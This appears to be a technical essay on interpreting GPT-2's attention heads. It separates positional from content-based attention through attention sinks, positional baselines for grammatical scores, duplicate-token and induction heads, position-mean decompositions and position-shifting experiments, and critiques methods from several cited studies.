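Leaving out position 0 can also lead to a new misreading. Vig and Belinkov left it out when they measured how much of each head's attention comes from each part of speech. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so each token i contributes 1 − a_i0 to this measure, wherever the rest of its attention goes. The measure therefore shows at which tokens a head attends to something other than position 0. In the early layers, where heads put little attention on position 0, each part of speech contributed roughly in proportion to its frequency. The ten heads with the most attention from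 punctuation are all in the last six layers, and they are better described as attending less to position 0 from punctuation than from other tokens.

A repeated list of tokens can also reveal an induction head. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) used a list of 500 common tokens in random order, followed by the same list again. They recorded the attention scores from each token in the second copy to the tokens around its counterpart in the first, and averaged over ten random orders to reduce the influence of word meanings. They used models with GPT-2's architecture that they had trained themselves.

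In this design, a token l places after the earlier copy is always 500 − l places before the query, so a head's preference for a certain distance is mixed up with its preference for a certain place relative to the match. Mistry and colleagues separated the two by fitting a straight line to the scores more than 50 places from the match and subtracting that line from all the scores. In heads 7.3 and 8.4 of one model, a peak remained just after the match. Subtraction works for scores before softmax, but attention weights would require division.

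The straight line fit the scores of models trained on the smallest dataset, Wikitext-103. In the models trained on larger samples of web text, scores often changed with distance in more complicated ways, and Mistry and colleagues did not isolate the effect of distance.

The location of a peak in a head's average scores is weak evidence without the peak's size. Mistry and colleagues looked at the 21 positions from ten before the match to ten after it, and counted a head as an induction head if its average score was highest one position after the match. About 7 of 144 heads would meet this condition by chance. Four met it before any training, and 20 met it after 4,000 steps.

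### Neighbours that look like grammar

Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention in GPT-2 small connects words in a dependency relation, a grammatical link such as that between a verb and its object. Head 4.11 had the highest share, 42%. But it attends almost entirely to the previous token, and neighbouring tokens in their sentences also have a 42% chance of being in such a relation, so its position preference alone would produce that score.

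The same comparison works for a head that attends at several distances. If w(d) is the share of its attention at distance d, and q(d) is the chance that two tokens at that distance are related, position alone gives an expected score of

w(1)q(1) + w(2)q(2) + w(3)q(3) + …

In Vig and Belinkov's data, the share of token pairs that are grammatically related, q, is 0.42 at distance 1, 0.07 at distance 5 and 0.02 at distance 10. A head that divided its attention equally between distances 1 and 5 would therefore get a grammatical score of about 0.25 without responding to grammar. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, this score correlated at −0.73 with average attention distance, so ranking heads by raw score largely sorts them by how near their attention falls.

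The same difficulty arose in research on BERT. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) notes that a noun's determiner, such as "the" in "the dog", is often the word immediately before it. Some of BERT's heads predict particular relations well, but for many relations the model is only slightly better than a simple baseline.

If a head's score equals the positional baseline, position is enough to explain the score, but the head may still respond to grammar in ways that don't change the total. A score above the baseline doesn't prove that the head uses grammar, because words in a grammatical relation also tend to share a topic or belong to the same name. Random tokens are a more direct test because they have no grammar, so a head that keeps its attention pattern on them can produce it without grammar.

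Vig and Belinkov also proposed a measure of how much a head's attention depends on the text:

variability = Σ |a_ij − ā_ij| / (2 Σ a_ij)

Here ā_ij is the average weight from position i to position j over all sentences, and the sums cover all sentences and pairs of positions. A head with the same weights in every sentence scores 0. If a head gives all its attention to one position in half the sentences and to another in the rest, both average weights are 0.5, and so is its variability. Head 4.11 scored 0.004, lower than any other head.

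A head with a low variability score may still respond to content in ways that ordinary text rarely triggers. Heads 2.2 and 3.3, for example, stop favouring the previous token when it is identical to the current one. Vig and Belinkov calculated variability from only the first ten tokens of each sentence, where such repetitions are rare.

A high score may come from the sink at position 0. For example, a head might attend only to the previous token and position 0, giving the previous token a weight of 1 in one sentence and 0.1 in another. With position 0 left out, the average is 0.55 and the variability is 0.9/2.2, or 0.41. Yet the head attends to the same remaining token in both sentences, and only the weight on that token depends on the text.

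### Three heads that find copies

Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token, so researchers call them duplicate-token heads. In a text where no word occurs more than twice, their attention can look much the same. But the kernels of heads 0.1 and 0.10 fall off with distance, while head 0.5's kernel is nearly uniform, with a query bias that favours the start of the text.

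The difference shows up when a text has two earlier copies, say 10 and 200 tokens back, that match the query equally well. With an exponential kernel and a window of 50 tokens, the nearer copy gets exp(190/50) ≈ 45 times as much weight as the older one. With a uniform kernel they get the same weight, and even a slight preference for the start of the text gives the older copy more. A text with only one earlier copy is a poor test, because in heads 0.1 and 0.5 a match outweighs almost any difference in position.

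Head 0.10 also matches tokens less strictly. It gives some attention to similar tokens, and for personal pronouns it attends more to a word the pronoun could refer to than to an earlier copy of the pronoun. A test that used only "he" and "she" could therefore miss its response to duplicates.

These differences may explain why the heads contribute to different tasks. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it has to detect that "John" has already appeared. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are the most active duplicate-token heads in this task, where the copies are only a few words apart. Head 0.5 may be more useful for copies much further back, perhaps to provide input to later induction heads, but this is a guess based on its kernel.

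Duplicate-token heads can also look positional. The current token is always visible and matches itself perfectly, so these heads attend to the current position when there is no earlier copy. Vig and Belinkov describe a head in layer 0 that attends mainly to the current token, and they treat it as focused on position. Content matching would produce the same pattern in their data, where sentences averaged 27.7 tokens and words often had no earlier copy.

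Repeating a word can show whether the head attends by position or by matching tokens. If it attends by position, its attention will stay on the current token, whereas if it matches tokens, some attention will go to the earlier copy. In the second case, with a window of 50 tokens and a copy 20 tokens back, the current token would get about 60% of the attention on the pair and the earlier copy about 40%.

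Kernels describe how position affects attention among tokens whose content matches equally well, but not which content matches well. They are also most reliable in layer 0. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) similarly divides attention into positional and content-dependent parts, and it analyzes only the first layer of models that add position embeddings to their token vectors.

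### Positional heads that also respond to tokens

A head with a clear positional pattern may still depend on the words. One can check this by changing the tokens while keeping the positions fixed.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a precise version of this test in a different model. One of that model's heads attends to the opening bracket that matches a closing one. The experiment replaced the key at that opening bracket with a key from another sequence that had a different type of opening bracket at the same position. Over 6,212 pairs, average attention to the bracket fell from 0.183 to 0.063. The position was the same, so the drop came from the key's content. The remaining 0.063 may also depend on content, because the replacement key still came from an opening bracket.

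Replacing a key inside one head gives a clearer result than replacing a word in the prompt, because a new word changes the state of later tokens through attention in earlier layers and may change the query as well as the key. A replacement word should have the same number of tokens as the original. In GPT-2, " Alexander" is one token and " Neel" is two, so swapping them shifts the position of every later token.

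If attention falls when only the key token changes, the head responds to the key's content, but it may attend more to certain tokens whatever the query is. In head 0.7, for example, the query bias raises the scores of rare tokens for every query. Showing that a head matches the key to the query requires a second test, in which the key stays the same and a different query token reduces the attention.

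*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) measures positional and symbolic (content-based) attention separately, so a head can score high on both. In the models it examines, which use rotary position embeddings, early heads tend to be more positional and late heads more symbolic. A high score on both does not always mean that a head uses both kinds of information. One example in the paper is a head that spreads its attention evenly. Its pattern stays the same when the tokens are rearranged, so it fits both descriptions but is not strong evidence for either.

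Position and content are also harder to separate when the model computes a kind of position from the text. Nanda's *Tiny Mech Interp Projects* tests whether GPT-2 small tracks the position of each word as well as each token. The prompts had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Given the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of a word, a simple classifier could often identify which of the seven words it was. It did better than chance even among tokens at the same token position, most clearly for the early words.

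A head that used information about where words begin could attend to the previous word, which might be one, two or three tokens back. Its attention would move if the words began at different tokens, even if the token positions stayed fixed. The definition used here would therefore classify it as content-based, although it follows the order of the words rather than their meaning.

Nanda presents the result as a few hours of rough work. Word number and token position were correlated in the prompts, and the classifier may have used the space at the start of some tokens. The experiment did not test whether GPT-2 uses the word number, and information that a classifier can read from the residual stream may have no effect on any attention head.

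### Separating position from text by averaging

In later layers, one can estimate how much of the residual stream depends on position by averaging over many texts. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, by Song and Zhong, writes the state of text c at position t as a sum of four vectors:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

The global mean μ is the average state over all texts and positions. The position mean pos_t is the average state at position t across texts, minus μ, and the context mean ctx_c is the average state of text c across positions, minus μ. The remainder resid_{c,t} is what is left of the state at position t in text c after subtracting the other three terms.

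For example, with one coordinate, suppose text A has the values 5 and 7 at two positions, and text B has 1 and 7. The global mean is 5. The position means differ from it by −2 and 2, and the context means differ from it by 1 for A and −1 for B. The first value of A is then 5 = 5 − 2 + 1 + 1, where the last 1 is the remainder.

"Context" here means the whole text, so ctx_c mostly captures the text's topic. In GPT-2, context means had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 for passages from the same document and 0.10 for passages from different documents. Information about individual tokens goes largely into resid_{c,t}. Song and Zhong therefore study content-based attention using cvec_{c,t} = ctx_c + resid_{c,t}.

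The position means in GPT-2 occupy only about 11 dimensions, averaged over layers, and are nearly at right angles to the context means. On OpenWebText, their cosine similarity to the context means was about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for a random baseline. Position and topic therefore stay largely separate beyond the input layer.

They also compared the strength of the position means with that of the full states after subtracting μ. The ratio was 1.00 before layer 0 and still 0.97 after eight layers, then fell to 0.84, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.08 after each of the last four. The ratio depends on the text, and for program code it had already fallen to 0.81 after four layers. Position varies strongly along a few directions, while content is spread over many more. Because the ratio compares only the largest extent in any single direction, 0.97 does not mean that position accounts for 97% of the variance.

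Leaving out μ, the score of a query at i for a key at j splits into four parts, with W = W_Q W_Kᵀ/8:

pos_i W pos_jᵀ + pos_i W cvec_jᵀ + cvec_i W pos_jᵀ + cvec_i W cvec_jᵀ

Song and Zhong plotted each part separately and found that the first mainly produces attention to neighbouring tokens. The last produces attention to identical tokens and, in induction heads, to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. This agrees with the way induction heads shift their attention when a repeated sequence gets shorter.

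The result for neighbours is harder to apply to head 4.11, one of the heads they plot, because the head's attention pattern persisted when Yedidia blurred the position-dependent part of the residual stream. If the head used only that part to locate the previous token, the blurring should have disrupted the pattern. Both results could hold if position means create a general preference for nearby tokens and information from earlier heads identifies the previous one. Removing each of the four parts in turn and recomputing the softmax would be a stronger test than looking at their plots.

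The four-part formula also leaves out the query bias, which creates much of the preference for recent tokens in layer 0 and part of the sink in later layers. The global mean has a similar effect, because μ W pos_jᵀ raises the scores of the same positions for every query. Song and Zhong find that in over 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional score is highest at the current token for more than 80% of positions. Their calculation includes μ, and without it the score would be highest at the current token for fewer positions.

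Position 0 is missing because Song and Zhong removed the first token to keep its attention sink from distorting their results. Their texts were also 512 tokens long, half of GPT-2's maximum, so the position means cover only about one turn of the helix.

Averaging also has limits. If the sampled texts all began at the start of a document, typical opening words would affect the position means at the first few positions. Conversely, much of a feature such as Nanda's word number would end up in the remainder, because the feature depends on how each text divides into tokens. Song and Zhong did not examine the remainder closely, but they note that it is not negligible.

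### Moving a text along the position table

The tests so far change the tokens or average over them. One can also keep the tokens and change their position embeddings. Instead of e_i + p_i, the model receives

x_i = e_i + p_{i+k}

so that a sentence starts at position k while its words, their order and the distances between them stay the same. A head that depends only on content and relative distance should keep its pattern.

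In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) shifted the positions of sentences from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. They measured how local or far-reaching each head's attention was on 5,000 of the sentences. Shifts of 100, 200 and 300 changed the attention patterns drastically in every layer of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2's predictions were best with no shift. The researchers conclude that models with learned position embeddings rely too much on absolute position.

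This seems to conflict with the kernels of layer 0, which keep much the same shape as the query moves through a text. But a shifted sentence also has fewer tokens before each position than GPT-2's training data did. In training, the token at position 300 always had 300 tokens before it, but in a shifted sentence it may have only ten. The causal mask then gives the model evidence that the token is near the start of a text, while the position embedding indicates that it is far from the start. This mismatch may change the heads' patterns even if they depend only on relative distance in normal inputs.

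Shifting every position also removes p_0 from the input, and with it most of the attention sink. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by keeping a special token at the first position and shifting only the tokens after it, so with k = 100 the positions run 0, 101, 102 and so on. A missing p_0 can't explain their results, but their inputs contain a gap in the position numbers that never occurred in training.

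Their code example shows how hard it is to change position alone. GPT-2 medium continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with "the" when the tokens are shifted by about ten positions. The shifted prompt starts with two special tokens that the original lacks, so the shift may not be the only cause. The printed code also numbers the original tokens from 1, while its comments show them numbered from 0, so it is unclear whether the first run included p_0.

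The helical shape of the position table suggests that 512 and 256 would be more informative values of k. On the idealised helix, a shift of 512 only moves every position a fixed distance along the axis. Moving the keys this way adds the same amount to every score, which softmax cancels, so apart from the effects of LayerNorm, only the query's movement along the axis can change a layer-0 pattern. A shift of 256 also moves every position to the opposite side of the circle. Comparing the two shifts would help to separate the circle's effect from that of the axis, whereas shifts of 100, 200 and 300 all move positions around the circle and along the axis at once.

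Putting k tokens of unrelated text in front of the sentence gives GPT-2 a more familiar input, with p_0 present and no skipped positions. Sinha and colleagues avoided this because the added text influences how the model processes the sentence. Leaving the added tokens out of the attention pattern and rescaling the rest doesn't remove what earlier layers have already copied from them. Neither adding text nor shifting the position numbers changes position alone, so a result that appears with both methods is more convincing than one that appears only with shifted position numbers.

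### One head with two functions

Describing a single head may take several of these tests. For example, a hypothetical head could give 0.60 of its attention to position 0, 0.25 to an earlier noun that matches the current token, and 0.15 to all other tokens combined. Someone looking at a plot of these weights might conclude that the head mainly refers back to the opening word.

Replacing the opening word leaves the attention weight at 0.60, so the head is not responding to that word. Replacing p_0, the position embedding for the first position, would show whether the attention depends on it.

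Excluding position 0, the noun gets 0.25/0.40, or 0.625, of the attention. Suppose that in other texts, where the token at that distance is not a match, its average share is 0.10. This average also has to exclude position 0. In texts where position 0 gets 0.60, a share of 0.10 would appear on the plot as a weight of only 0.04. Comparing 0.10 with the unadjusted 0.25 would therefore understate the difference.

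The noun's odds are 0.625/0.375, or 1.67, while position alone would give 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. The noun's content therefore multiplies its odds by 15 relative to the average of the other tokens, which is an advantage of ln 15, or about 2.7, in the score after division by 8. The head is both a sink head and a matching head.

Replacing the earlier noun with an unrelated noun of the same token length would test whether the head responds to the match or to nouns in general. If the head scores the replacement like an average token, the noun's share of the attention outside position 0 should fall to about 0.10. The weight on position 0 should rise from 0.60 to 0.78, because softmax redistributes the weight lost by the matching noun. Attention to position 0 can therefore change with the text even when the head does not respond to the first word.

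These weights still don't measure how much information the head moves from each token, because the value vectors differ in length. If the short value vector at position 0 had length 0.2 and the noun's had length 4, position 0 would contribute a vector of length 0.12 and the noun one of length 1. The noun would contribute about eight times as much as position 0, with less than half the attention.

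The value vector at a noun's position contains more than the noun itself, so a head that attends to the noun may be using information that earlier heads copied there from other words. Later layers may also not use the head's output. One way to check is to replace the value vector at the noun's position, keep every attention weight the same, and see whether GPT-2's prediction changes.
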